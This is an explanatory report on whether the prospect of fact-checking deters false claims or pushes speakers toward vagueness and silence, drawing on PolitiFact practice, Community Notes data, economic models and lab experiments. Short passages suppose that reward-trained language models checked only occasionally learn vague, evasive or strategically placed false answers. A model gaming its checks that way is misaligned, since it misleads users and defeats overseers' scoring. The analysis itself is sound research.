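# Whether the prospect of being fact-checked changes what speakers claim

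## How fact-checking works and how a speaker can respond to it

In fact-checking, reporters research a claim someone has made in public and publish a verdict on whether it is true. In the United States, it grew out of the "ad watch" reports that newspapers ran on campaign advertising in the 1990s. *Why do journalists fact-check?* (Graves, Nyhan and Reifler, 2016) traces the rise of fact-checking to three full-time operations: FactCheck.org, which opened in 2003, and PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker, which both opened in 2007.

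Fact-checkers mostly say that they work for their readers, and PolitiFact's writers have denied that their job is to change what politicians say. But they can check only a small fraction of public speech, and a verdict on one claim doesn't directly affect the many that nobody checked. If fact-checking improves those too, it must be because speakers choose their words differently when they know they might be checked. Political scientists, economists and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to find out whether speakers do this, and what they say instead.

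### From claim to verdict

PolitiFact, for example, has published its method. Its staff search speeches, transcripts, press releases, advertisements and social media for statements to check. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) lists the questions they ask about each one: whether it rests on a verifiable fact, whether it might leave a misleading impression, whether it is significant or just a slip of the tongue, whether other people will repeat it, and whether a typical listener would wonder if it was true.

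A reporter then tries to reach the speaker, who carries the burden of proof. The reporter also looks for earlier fact-checks, searches databases, consults experts and goes to original documents. Under PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, a campaign's own account never suffices. The draft article comes with a proposed rating on a six-point scale:

- True: accurate, with nothing significant missing
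- Mostly True: accurate, but in need of clarification or further information
- Half True: partly accurate, but missing important details or context
- Mostly False: some truth in it, but silent on critical facts that would change the impression
- False: inaccurate
- Pants on Fire: inaccurate and ridiculous

At PolitiFact, three editors go over the draft with the reporter. They discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it has another reading, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact has ruled on similar statements. A ruling needs two of the three editors' votes, but Louis Jacobson, PolitiFact's chief correspondent, told the Greek journalism organisation iMEdD in 2026 that the editors usually agree without voting.

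Fact-checkers can check only verifiable claims, meaning statements specific enough that evidence could show them to be true or false. The Observatory's *How We Observe*, the method page of a university fact-checking project in Wisconsin, gives typical examples: a fall in median wages, a comparison between counties, a detail of a candidate's biography. PolitiFact does not rate opinions, and it allows politicians some hyperbole. Sherman, Abels and colleagues (2024), in *What PolitiFact learned in 1,000 fact-checks of Donald Trump*, add that PolitiFact left some of Trump's statements unrated because they were predictions, were too vague, or depended on a question nobody could answer yet. PolitiFact may still write an article about such a statement, but it adds nothing to the speaker's scorecard.

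Whether a claim can be fact-checked can depend on its phrasing. In September 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, said that Republicans had "effectively ended medical research" in the United States. PolitiFact rated this Mostly False because even the deep cut that Trump proposed would leave the National Institutes of Health with more than $27 billion for 2026 (Hine, 2025, *How about a little less Trump?*). PolitiFact would have had nothing to rate if Jeffries had made much the same point by saying that Republicans hold medical research in contempt.

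### How much fact-checkers cover

The Duke Reporters' Lab has kept a census of fact-checkers since 2014. Its *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in 116 countries on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened during 2025 and more than thirty stopped. The US total fell from 65 to 61, and The Washington Post ended its Fact Checker column after the columnist, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout.

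Most of these projects are small. Of the 141 organisations that answered the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 61.7 percent had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3 percent had cut staff during 2025. Part of the trouble is that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had long paid outside fact-checkers to review posts but ended that programme in the United States in early 2025. The programme formally continues in other countries, and 56.2 percent of the surveyed organisations took part in it last year.

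Fact-checking is sparse, meaning that fact-checkers examine a small share of the claims a speaker makes. PolitiFact has rated Donald Trump more than any other politician, with 1,000 ratings between 2011 and January 2024 and about 1,300 by 2026. Yet the Post's team, which tried to log every false or misleading statement of his first term alone, counted 30,573, including repeats. Fact-checkers cover other politicians even less. *Zero Lies!* (2026), an analysis by NewsBusters, a site hostile to PolitiFact, found 43 ratings of elected or appointed officials in the first three months of 2026. That is about one every two days for all the officials in the country, and a state legislator may never receive one. The detection probability, or the chance that someone checks a given false claim and finds it false, is therefore low for most speakers.

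Social media companies have tried to widen coverage by having users do the fact-checking. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short corrections called Community Notes, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm infers each rater's political leaning from past ratings, and a note appears under the post only if raters from both sides find it helpful. This prevents one side from getting its own notes published alone, but it also keeps most notes from appearing. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that 40,791 of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 reached the public, a little under 10 percent. Nearly four in five human-written notes got no verdict, either because too few people rated them or because their support came from one side. Among notes that did get a verdict, half waited about six hours or more, and one in ten waited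 close to two days.

Those percentages describe only notes that somebody wrote. Coverage looks no better when measured against false posts. *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, searched X for false claims about the November 2026 midterm elections and found notes on 13 posts, with 93.1 percent of the false claims unflagged. Meta has adopted a notes system to replace its American fact-checkers. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3 percent of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

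AI has changed who writes the notes more than how many notes people see. Since September 2025, X has accepted notes from AI writers, which are accounts that use a language model (a program that generates text) to scan posts and draft corrections. In the R Street data, 18.0 percent of AI notes reached the public, against 8.9 percent of human ones. By May 2026, AI notes made up 53.6 percent of newly displayed notes, according to a running tally, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Human raters still decide what appears, and Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, treat the raters' limited attention as the core constraint. In the R Street data, 71.5 percent of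 AI notes were also in the queue.

Users of X can have a claim checked without waiting for a fact-checker by tagging Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post and asking whether it is true. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found 447,083 such requests between March and September 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Counting other phrasings and a second chatbot, Perplexity, they estimate almost 1.4 million requests. No newsroom could answer that many, but no editor vouches for a chatbot's answer, and it is far from clear that a speaker loses much in votes, reputation or money because of one. Chatbots may also replace some of the older checking. Users proposed substantially fewer Community Notes after Grok arrived, though the researchers do not claim that Grok was the cause.

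### What a speaker can do about it

Suppose a governor's state has gained 20,000 jobs, but the governor would like to claim 50,000 in a speech that a fact-checker might hear. The governor can give the true figure, or leave out jobs and talk about roads. The governor can also make an unverifiable claim, one that no available evidence could settle, such as that the state is "roaring back". Or the governor can claim 50,000 anyway and repeat it in later speeches.

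If the governor drops the false figure because of the penalty that might follow, that is deterrence, whatever replaces the figure. The replacement matters a great deal to the public, because voters learn something if they hear "20,000" but not if they hear about roads or about roaring back. This report uses "substitution" to mean replacing a false verifiable claim with silence or an unverifiable claim. A fact-checker's records cannot be used to tell substitution from an honest correction, since honesty, silence and vagueness all appear as one fewer False rating.

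Omission is harder to classify. The governor might truthfully report the 20,000 jobs but not mention the unfavourable fact that most are seasonal. PolitiFact's scale covers some omissions, because its Half True and Mostly False ratings both penalise missing facts, but an editor has to notice what is missing. Jacobson told iMEdD that Barack Obama was a very careful speaker who might still emphasise some things and pass over less flattering ones.

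He contrasted Obama with Trump, who, he said, keeps repeating claims that fact-checkers have debunked. By mid-2016, PolitiFact (2016) had already checked Trump four times on his claim that the United States is the world's most highly taxed nation. A speaker who does this may have judged that the claim helps him more than the verdict hurts him. He may also believe the claim, and the threat of exposure does little to deter someone who expects the check to support him.

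### Three questions that sound like one

The question of whether fact-checking keeps politicians honest could be about the effect of having fact-checkers at all, of reminding politicians about them, or of politicians being fact-checked themselves. These effects may differ.

The existence question compares the world as it is with a world that has no fact-checkers. It is the question most people care about. It is also the hardest to study because fact-checking organizations do not open in random places at random times.

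A reminder study prompts some speakers to think about fact-checkers, for instance by sending the speakers a letter, without changing the fact-checking itself. It measures only the effect of the reminder. If every politician in the study already worried about PolitiFact, the letter might change nothing, even if PolitiFact's existence had a large effect. A letter might also strongly affect people who had never thought about fact-checking, but only for a few weeks, because they would soon forget it.

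The experience question concerns speakers who have already received a negative fact-check (a published verdict that a claim of theirs is false or misleading) or found a Community Note under one of their posts. They have seen how a verdict affects them, which other speakers can only guess at. A politician who loses no votes over a False rating could well become less worried about fact-checks than before.

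A user can warn a language model that someone will verify its answer, which resembles a reminder. Training by reward changes the model itself. The model produces many answers, a person or another program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When the score comes from a fact-checker, training favors any answer that avoids a bad score, which can include vague or very short answers as well as true ones.

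### How researchers look for an effect

The cleanest method is a randomised experiment, in which researchers decide by lot who receives the treatment. The two groups then differ beforehand only by chance, so a large enough difference afterwards can be attributed to the treatment. In one such experiment, during the 2014 campaign, Graves and colleagues sent political reporters at US newspapers messages about fact-checking. Messages that stressed its professional prestige led to more fact-checking coverage than in a control group, but messages about reader demand had no significant effect.

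Where nobody can randomise, researchers often turn to difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

If false claims fall from 10 per speech to 6 in states where a fact-checker opens, and from 10 to 8 elsewhere, the estimated effect is a fall of 2 per speech, because the other 2 would presumably have happened anyway. The method's weak point is its assumption that false claims would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the fact-checkers, since no one can observe whether they would have.

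Graves and colleagues used this design to test whether newspapers copy a local rival that takes up fact-checking. By 2012 PolitiFact had partner newspapers in eleven states. Between the 2008 and 2012 elections, the average number of articles mentioning fact-checking at newspapers without a partnership rose from 12 to 26. The rise was about the same in states with a PolitiFact partner as in states without one, so the partners had no detectable influence on their neighbours. To test the parallel-trends assumption, the researchers compared the two groups from 2004 to 2008, before any partnership existed, and found that mentions of fact-checking had grown at similar rates in both.

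### Why a tally of ratings misleads

Both designs need a measure of how often speakers are wrong, but the archive of published fact-checks is a bad one. Bill Adair, then PolitiFact's editor, said in 2009 that if his staff thought an official was wrong, "then we will fact-check it" (quoted in Smart Politics, 2011). Holan (2018), in *PolitiFact is not biased*, says that people who make a series of inaccurate statements get more checks. PolitiFact also leans towards the party in power, according to Hine, and it may rate a repeated claim several times.

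The way reporters choose which claims to check can make a politician seem much less accurate than they are. In a hypothetical case, a politician makes 1,000 verifiable claims, of which 100 are false. Reporters are good at spotting likely errors, so they check one in ten of the false claims and one in a hundred of the true ones. The archive then holds 10 negative ratings and 9 positive ones, which makes the politician appear to be wrong 53 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

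Critics who try to prove bias from PolitiFact's archive face the same difficulty. NewsBusters counted 32 ratings of Republicans and 11 of Democrats, and found that 22 of the Republican ratings were Mostly False or worse, compared with none of the Democratic ones. That gap could come from prejudice at PolitiFact, a real difference in accuracy, or the habit of watching the party in power, and the tally alone is not enough to determine which.

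Changes in a politician's fact-check ratings over time are a worse guide to deterrence than the levels. Suppose a politician's negative ratings fall from 10 to 5. The politician may have replaced half of the false claims with true ones, or with boasts too vague to rate. Or the politician may not have changed at all, and the fact-checker may have laid off half its reporters. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to score claims that fact-checkers did not choose, such as every statement in a set of speeches or a random sample of them.

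## What theory predicts when only some claims are checked

Take again the governor whose state has gained 20,000 jobs and who would like to claim 50,000. Suppose that the true figure is worth t to the governor, in votes or anything else, that the false figure is worth f, and that a vague boast such as "roaring back" is worth v. A fact-checker catches the false figure with probability p, and the governor then pays a penalty L. On average the false claim is worth

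f − pL

and the governor picks whichever of the three options is worth most.

Suppose the false claim of 50,000 jobs is worth f = 10 to the governor, the boast of "roaring back" is worth v = 6, the true figure is worth t = 4, and being caught in a false claim subtracts L = 100. Without fact-checking, the governor claims 50,000 jobs. Each percentage point of detection probability lowers the expected value of that claim by 1, so at 4 percent it is worth 6, the same as the boast. Above 4 percent, the governor switches to the boast. Further checking has no effect, even if it catches every false claim, because the boast is still worth more than the true figure.

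If voters are tired of boasts and v is only 3, the governor lies while p is below 6 percent and gives the true figure above that. Stopping the lie takes slightly more checking than before, but the public then gets the truth. In general, the governor stops lying once p exceeds the gap between f and the larger of t and v, divided by L. The governor then tells the truth if t is larger and makes the vague claim if v is larger, which depends mostly on the audience. Fact-checkers can raise p, but if voters reward vagueness more than the truth, the result will be substitution.

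The expected penalty is p times L, so sparse checking can work if L is large. With L = 1,000 and v = 3, a detection probability of 0.6 percent would be enough. With L = 5, even certain detection would not deter the false claim, because the false figure would still be worth 5 and the true one 4. A politician whose supporters disregard a False rating may face a penalty this small.

The model assumes that the governor knows the true figure, roughly knows p and cares only about the average result. It also assumes that nobody penalises a true claim by mistake. If fact-checkers wrongly condemned 2 percent of true claims, the true figure would be worth 4 − 2 = 2, and the governor would prefer even the boast that is worth 3. Vague claims do not carry this risk. In *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, Kitano and Yanagita (2026) describe a speaker who plans for the worst that fact-checking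 or other outside information might add to a message. They assume that a speaker who gives no information leaves nothing to verify.

### What a vague claim is worth

The value of v depends on what listeners infer from vagueness, and economists have studied this with two opposite assumptions about lying.

In models of "cheap talk", anyone can say anything without penalty. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic version. A sender knows something about the world that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver hears it and then acts. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

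Suppose that the health of the state's economy lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the governor wants voters to think it is 0.1 better than it is. Exact figures are useless because the governor would add 0.1 every time if voters believed them. But voters can believe two rough claims, "weak" for anything below 0.3 and "strong" for anything above. Voters who hear "weak" guess 0.15, the middle of that range, and voters who hear "strong" guess 0.65. A governor whose economy stands at exactly 0.3 would like them to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so no governor on either side of the line wants to switch claims.

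Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in every equilibrium of their model, the speaker reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Communication can become more precise as the two sides' interests converge. If the governor wants to look as good as possible, as most candidates do, listeners learn nothing even from "strong", because every governor would say it. In these models, a vague claim is therefore sometimes the most precise one a listener can believe, and a speaker who makes it isn't necessarily being evasive.

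The other tradition assumes that speakers can keep quiet but cannot lie, as if pL were too large for anyone to risk. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the central argument in 1981. Suppose governors have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can either reveal the score or say nothing. If all of them said nothing, voters would assume the average, 50. Every governor above 50 would then do better to speak up. That leaves only governors below 50 in the silent group, so voters revise their guess to 25, and those above 25 speak up too. The process continues until only a governor with a score of 0 has no reason to speak. Voters then take silence to mean the lowest score, so v drops to the bottom of the scale, and every governor above 0 truthfully reveals the score.

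The argument fails if the audience can't tell whether a silent speaker has anything to reveal, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose half the governors have no score to report. Voters can't tell whether a silent governor has a low score or no score, so governors with low scores can benefit from staying silent. Governors who score above about 41 reveal their scores, those who score lower stay silent, and voters treat a silent governor as if they had scored about 41. If only a tenth of governors lacked a score, that figure would be about 24.

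In the version where silence is worth 41, even checkers who made lying impossible would get the truth from a governor with a score of 60 but nothing from a governor with a score of 20. Only bad news is withheld, and how much depends on the subject. Voters can assume that a governor has seen the official job figures, so silence about them suggests bad news, but they can't be sure that the governor has seen an unpublished forecast. Voters also have to notice the silence. These models assume that they do, and experimenters have since tested that assumption in the laboratory.

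### When bigger lies cost more

Most real speakers can lie and can choose how far to stretch the truth, but they lose something by doing so. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds this loss to the cheap-talk model. The loss grows with the distance between the claim and the truth, and each further step away adds more to it than the one before. It might come from random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

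Nearly all speakers exaggerate in the resulting equilibrium, and listeners know it. For example, governors might habitually overstate the number of new jobs by 10,000, and voters might habitually subtract 10,000. Voters would then credit a governor who truthfully said 20,000 with only 10,000, so telling the truth would hurt that governor. Voters are not systematically fooled, but the governors all suffer the penalties of lying and gain nothing on average. Nobody can claim more than the top of the scale, so speakers with the best news all make the same highest claim.

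Kartik's speakers exaggerate less as the penalty for lying rises, and as it falls towards zero, everyone claims to be the best and the claims become uninformative. These speakers trim the lie gradually, whereas the governor in the three-option model abandons it entirely at some level of p. Which is more realistic depends on how the penalty varies with the size of the lie. PolitiFact rates a slight overstatement less harshly than a wild one, which should encourage trimming. If a Mostly False rating hurt a campaign as much as a Pants on Fire, a speaker willing to risk a lie might as well tell a large one.

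Kartik also lets the speaker stay silent or be vague without penalty. He finds an equilibrium in which the speaker gains nothing by doing so, because listeners take silence to mean the lowest possible figure and "between 20,000 and 50,000 jobs" to mean 20,000. This is the Grossman and Milgrom argument again, and it needs the same suspicious audience. A simple version of his model also has an equilibrium in which every speaker stays silent and listeners learn nothing. He sets it aside on technical grounds about how listeners should interpret an unexpected message.

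### When being caught costs nothing

Suppose a fact-check tells voters that a claim is false but they don't hold the lie against the speaker, so that L = 0. Min and Ederer (2025) reach a discouraging result for this case in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*. In their model, the speaker commits in advance to how often to lie in each situation. Listeners know this pattern, as voters might know a politician's habits, and they also know the chance that a lie gets flagged.

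In their example, politicians always want war and voters want only good wars. Suppose war would be good in 100 of 300 decisions, and voters back a war if they think it at least 50 percent likely to be good. Honest politicians would get 100 wars. If they instead called all 100 good wars and 100 of the bad ones good, a war they called good would have a 50 percent chance of being good, so voters would back all 200.

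A fact-checker who catches one lie in five would flag 20 lies if the politicians still told 100. An unflagged "war is good" would then be true in 100 cases out of 180, which is more often than voters need to go along. The politicians therefore increase their lies to 125, each about a bad war. The checker flags 25, the other 100 get through, and the voters end up with the same 200 wars as before, half of them bad.

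Fact-checking increases the number of false claims in the model, consistent with the title of Marginal Revolution's *Fact Checking Increases Fake News* (2022). But the number of false claims that voters act on stays at 100, and voters are neither better nor worse off than they were without the checker.

Politicians can keep this up until they are lying about every bad war, which in this example happens when the checker catches half of all lies. If g is the chance that a war is good and h is how sure voters have to be before they back it, the general threshold is

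1 − g(1 − h) / [h(1 − g)]

With g = 1/3 and h = 1/2, the threshold is 50 percent. Better detection does help voters above it. At 75 percent, bad wars fall from 100 to 60. But Min and Ederer also find that above the threshold, politicians sometimes call a good war bad, because a checker who catches that lie tells voters that the war is good. It is hard to imagine a real politician doing this, and it makes sense only if getting caught carries no penalty.

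The result changes quickly once politicians face a penalty, L, for being caught lying. If the checker catches one lie in five, each extra lie wins a war four times out of five and brings the penalty once. Politicians would therefore stop lying if L exceeded four times the value of a war. Min and Ederer acknowledge that a sender who disliked being caught would face a trade-off that largely works against their result.

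The effect of better detection also depends on how often the politicians are bound by the pattern they announce. If it binds them only a third of the time, voters gain as detection improves to 25 percent, lose the whole gain at that point, and gain again only above 50 percent. Below 25 percent, voters are too suspicious for any unflagged claim to persuade them. Slightly better detection restores enough trust for the politicians to exploit.

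Vagueness is an even bigger problem for the checker in this model. Min and Ederer let the politicians say something like "war may be good or bad", which is never false. The politicians can say this about all 100 good wars and 100 of the bad ones, and admit that the remaining 100 are bad. Voters who hear the vague statement again face even odds and back the war. No one has lied, so a checker who could catch every lie would have nothing to flag. Detection also stops mattering when the truth can take three or more values, even if vague statements aren't allowed, partly because voters can no longer infer the truth from a caught lie.

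Min and Ederer say that their model is closer to flagging misinformation than to traditional fact-checking. In the model, listeners see a flag on some false claims, as with a Community Note, but cannot tell a claim that was checked and found true from one that was never checked. Voters can tell the difference when PolitiFact rates a claim True.

In other models, lie detection can make speakers more honest. In Balbuzanov's *Lies and consequences* (2019), the speaker and the listener have partly shared interests, and the speaker can reveal everything in equilibrium even if the listener detects fewer than half of all lies. Min and Ederer's model has no such shared interest, because its politicians want war whatever the facts. Min and Ederer also cite work by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas in which detection reduces lying by speakers who cannot commit to a pattern.

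### When listeners can check for themselves

Listeners might look up the facts themselves instead of relying on a journalist, and better tools should make that easier. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) show in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* that speakers can become less forthcoming when checking is easier.

The sender might be a company that wants people to buy a product and pays for public evidence about it, such as an independent test. The company can't misreport the result, but it can choose a more or less revealing test, or none. Each customer sees the result and then decides whether to pay to find out the truth. The company can lose a sale when a customer finds out that the product is bad, or gain one when a customer who wasn't going to buy finds out that it is good.

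To illustrate their formulas, suppose a product has a 20 percent chance of being good, customers buy if they think it at least 50 percent likely to be good, and public evidence is fairly expensive. At first the company pays for a test that either proves the product bad or leaves customers thinking it equally likely to be good or bad. The test proves the product bad 60 percent of the time. Otherwise, half the customers check for themselves, so on average 80 percent of customers learn the truth.

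When the cost of checking halves, the test brings in fewer sales because more of the people it would have persuaded go on to check, so the company stops paying for it. The share of customers who check doubles from 20 to 40 percent, but they are now the only customers who know the truth, so the number of informed customers falls by half.

The 2026 version of the paper finds that cheaper fact-checking can make the company more or less informative, depending on the cost of public evidence and on how much customers differ in the confidence they need before buying. When evidence is cheap, easier checking can lead the company to publish more. The earlier version, Lukyanov and Safaryan's *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, stated as its main result that cheaper checking makes the company less informative. That risk applies to speakers who would otherwise have paid to inform the public,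 and less to a governor who invents a job figure.

### When the checker also has a choice

So far p has been fixed, but a fact-checker decides whether a claim is worth checking, and that decision depends on how often speakers lie. Economists model this as an inspection game, as they do tax audits and ticket inspections.

The governor example can be extended by keeping f = 10, t = 4 and L = 100 but leaving out the vague boast. Checking a claim costs the fact-checker c, and catching a lie brings a benefit b, perhaps in readers or reputation, that is larger than c. If the governor always told the truth, the fact-checker would stop checking, and the governor would start lying. Always lying isn't stable either, because the fact-checker would always check and the governor would switch to the truth. In a stable outcome, both must therefore be somewhat unpredictable, with each leaving the other no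 clear best choice.

If the governor lies a fraction x of the time, a check costs c and brings in xb on average. The fact-checker is indifferent when these are equal, so

lying rate = c / b

The governor is indifferent when the false figure is worth as much as the true one, that is, when f − pL = t, so

checking rate = (f − t) / L

If a check costs 1 and a catch is worth 5, the governor lies 20 percent of the time and the fact-checker checks 6 percent of claims. Doubling the penalty, L, to 200 lowers the checking rate to 3 percent but leaves the lying rate at 20 percent, because L doesn't appear in the formula for the lying rate. The fact-checker does less work, but the public is lied to just as often. Lowering the cost of a check, c, to 0.5 reduces the lying rate to 10 percent.

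That conclusion assumes that the fact-checker can freely adjust how much it checks as the amount of lying changes. A newsroom with two reporters may check the same number of claims every week, however much politicians lie. In that case p is fixed, and a larger penalty deters lies, as in the three-option model. The conclusion also assumes that b stays the same when L rises. If a scandal that ends a career also brings in more readers, a larger penalty makes checking more attractive, and lying falls.

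A fact-checker who could credibly promise to keep checking would do better, because checking slightly more than 6 percent of claims would make the governor honest all the time. But the checks would then never catch anything, and an editor looking at the budget would want to stop. Levkun (2022), in *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking*, studies a fact-checker who can set a policy in advance and has goals of its own. In that model, the best policy is to check every claim if the cost is below a threshold and none if it is above, so checking only a few claims is never best.

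Putting the vague boast back into the inspection game makes things worse when v = 6. The governor now has no reason to give the true figure, so a fact-checker who hears a specific number can assume it is false and will check it. The governor expects this and says only "roaring back". As a result, the governor never lies, the fact-checker never checks, and the public learns nothing about jobs.

Speakers with different news behave differently, though, and *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) shows how all the responses can occur together. The speaker's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the speaker wants listeners to think it is as high as possible. Listeners can pay to learn whether a claim is true. In one example, speakers in the top half say so truthfully, and those in the bottom quarter falsely claim to be in the top half. The remaining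 quarter make the modest and true claim that they are between 1/4 and 1/2.

Listeners never check the modest claim, and they place those who make it at 3/8 on average. If speakers care only about the average impression they leave, listeners check 40 percent of high claims. A third of the people making the high claim are lying, so an unchecked high claim leaves an impression of 13/24. Listeners place a caught liar at 1/8. Lying therefore yields an average impression of 0.6 × 13/24 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 3/8, the same as making the modest claim. A middling speaker gains nothing by exaggerating, because a listener who catches the lie will mistake the speaker for someone much worse.

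That mistake is the only punishment in the model, and it would disappear if a check revealed the speaker's true quality and not just that the claim was false. A middling speaker caught exaggerating would then be seen as middling, and so be no worse off than if they had been honest. Everyone would risk exaggerating, and listeners would learn nothing from claims. Sadakane and Tam conclude that a bare verdict can serve the public better than a full account of the facts. I would hesitate to recommend bare verdicts to fact-checkers such as PolitiFact.

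 A politician who loses votes simply for having lied has something to fear from either kind of check, and voters can use the facts.

In the equilibrium that is best for listeners, the value of what they learn directly from checking exactly offsets the effort of checking. They gain only because the possibility of a check keeps some speakers honest, or at least modest. Listeners won't check if they already think too highly of speakers, because a lie would then be worth telling only if liars were rare, and rare lies aren't worth the effort of a search.

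### Random and predictable checks

An average detection probability can hide large differences between claims. Suppose the governor makes 100 verifiable claims a year, each with the payoffs above and v = 3, so that lying is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below 6 percent. A fact-checker has time to check eight claims. If it picks them at random, each false claim has an 8 percent chance of exposure, and the governor always tells the truth. If it always checks the eight claims about crime, the governor tells the truth about crime and lies in the other 92 claims.

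Concentrating checks on some claims can deter more lies than spreading them evenly. If the fact-checker has time to check only five of the 100 claims and draws them at random, each claim has a 5 percent chance of being checked, which is too low to deter any lies. The fact-checker could instead announce a random draw from only 80 of the claims. Each of those would have a 6.25 percent chance of being checked, and the governor would be truthful about all 80 but lie about the other 20. This works only if the draw is random within the 80 and the governor believes the announcement. The same arithmetic applies to a language model whose training reward depends on occasional checks.

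Real fact-checkers look for claims that seem wrong, which makes them partly predictable but can also make them more effective than random checking. In the earlier example of a politician with 1,000 claims, reporters needed 19 checks to give each lie a 10 percent chance of exposure, assuming they reached the right verdict. With 19 random checks, the chance would have been 1.9 percent.

Checking suspicious claims works better than checking at random only as long as speakers can't tell what makes a claim look suspicious. A politician who learns that reporters check round numbers and superlatives can tell the same lie with a more precise number, or save it for a local radio interview that fact-checkers are unlikely to hear. Random checking is less efficient against careless liars, but careful liars can't learn which claims will escape it.

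## Laboratory experiments on lying, vagueness and silence

A speaker who expects to be fact-checked may tell the truth, be vague or stay silent, depending on what each option is worth to them. These payoffs are hard to measure outside a laboratory, but in an experiment researchers can set them. Researchers also know the truth behind every message, so they can count lies and evasions directly.

In most of these experiments, people play sender-receiver games like those in the economic models, but for real money. The sender can usually earn more if the receiver believes something untrue.

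### Honesty without a penalty

Many people tell the truth even when lying would pay and carries no penalty. In the simplest test, which has no receiver, a participant draws a number at random, reports it to the experimenter, and earns more for a higher report. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind with more than 44,000 participants. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The paper concludes that people want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

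Experimenters can separate these two motives by varying whether they can see the true number. Someone who simply dislikes lying should behave the same either way, but someone who worries about looking like a liar may not. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) made this comparison in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*. Most liars claimed the highest number, but some claimed less. For example, someone who drew a 3 might report an 8 instead of a 10. These partial lies were more common when the experimenter could not see the true number.

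A likely reason is that reporting an 8 looks less suspicious than reporting a 10, but only to someone who doesn't know the true number was 3. In Kartik's model, speakers exaggerate less because bigger lies hurt them more. Here, participants seem to have held back partly to protect their image, and a check that reveals the true number removes that reason to hold back.

### When senders can be vague

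People who dislike lying might welcome a way to mislead without lying. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, tested this with 96 students at Tilburg University, who played 21 rounds in changing pairs. Both players decided whether to contribute to a joint project whose value was equally likely to be low, middle or high. Only the "leader" knew the value. The "follower" saw whether the leader had contributed and, in two of the three versions of the game, also received a message about the value.

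When the project's value was middle, both players earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did. A follower who let the leader contribute alone earned 100 and left the leader with 30. When the value was high, contributing was best for the follower too, so a leader with a middle-value project had a reason to hide the value and let the follower think it might be high. A hundred points were worth 70 euro cents.

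In one version, leaders had to name a single value. When the value was middle, they said so 28 percent of the time and claimed it was high 63 percent of the time. In another version, leaders could also name several values, such as "middle or high", or send a blank message. False claims of a high value fell to 28 percent of messages, and 40 percent were vague or blank. Leaders still stated the exact value 28 percent of the time, so the option to be vague reduced lying without making them more forthcoming.

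This experiment had no fact-checker and no fine, so the leaders presumably avoided lies because they disliked telling them. The lies were also fairly benign, since a follower who believed one earned 90 points instead of the 40 that both players would have earned by not contributing. People might find it harder to tell a lie that costs the listener money.

### A fine that applies only to false statements

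Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner (2017), in *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication*, added a penalty to a game in which misleading the receiver did harm. In Cologne, 282 participants played ten rounds as financial advisors and investors. Investment conditions were good or bad with equal probability. The advisor learned the conditions 60 percent of the time. Otherwise, the computer sent the investor the message "I do not know the investment conditions in this period".

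Advisors earned 11 units if the investor invested and 8 if not, whatever the conditions. Twelve units were worth one euro. Investors earned 12 units by investing in good conditions, 3 by investing in bad ones, and 6 by staying out. An advisor who knew that conditions were bad therefore had a reason to hide it.

Some advisors who knew the conditions could only call them good or bad, while others could also pretend not to know. In half of the groups, the researchers fined an advisor one unit for misstating the conditions if the investor then invested. They never fined an advisor for saying "I do not know", even when it was untrue. This resembles real life, where a fact-checker can rarely prove what a speaker knew. The table shows what advisors did when they knew that conditions were bad.

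| Version of the game | Said conditions were good | Said "I do not know" | Told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages, no fine | 70.3% | Not allowed | 29.7% |
| Two messages, fine | 50.0% | Not allowed | 50.0% |
| Three messages, no fine | 62.8% | 11.4% | 25.8% |
| Three messages, fine | 49.4% | 26.7% | 23.9% |

The fine made advisors more truthful only when they had no way to evade. When they could choose among three messages, it more than doubled the rate of feigned ignorance and had no detectable effect on how often they told the truth. Advisors replaced lies with evasion even though any lie that an investor acted on was certain to be fined.

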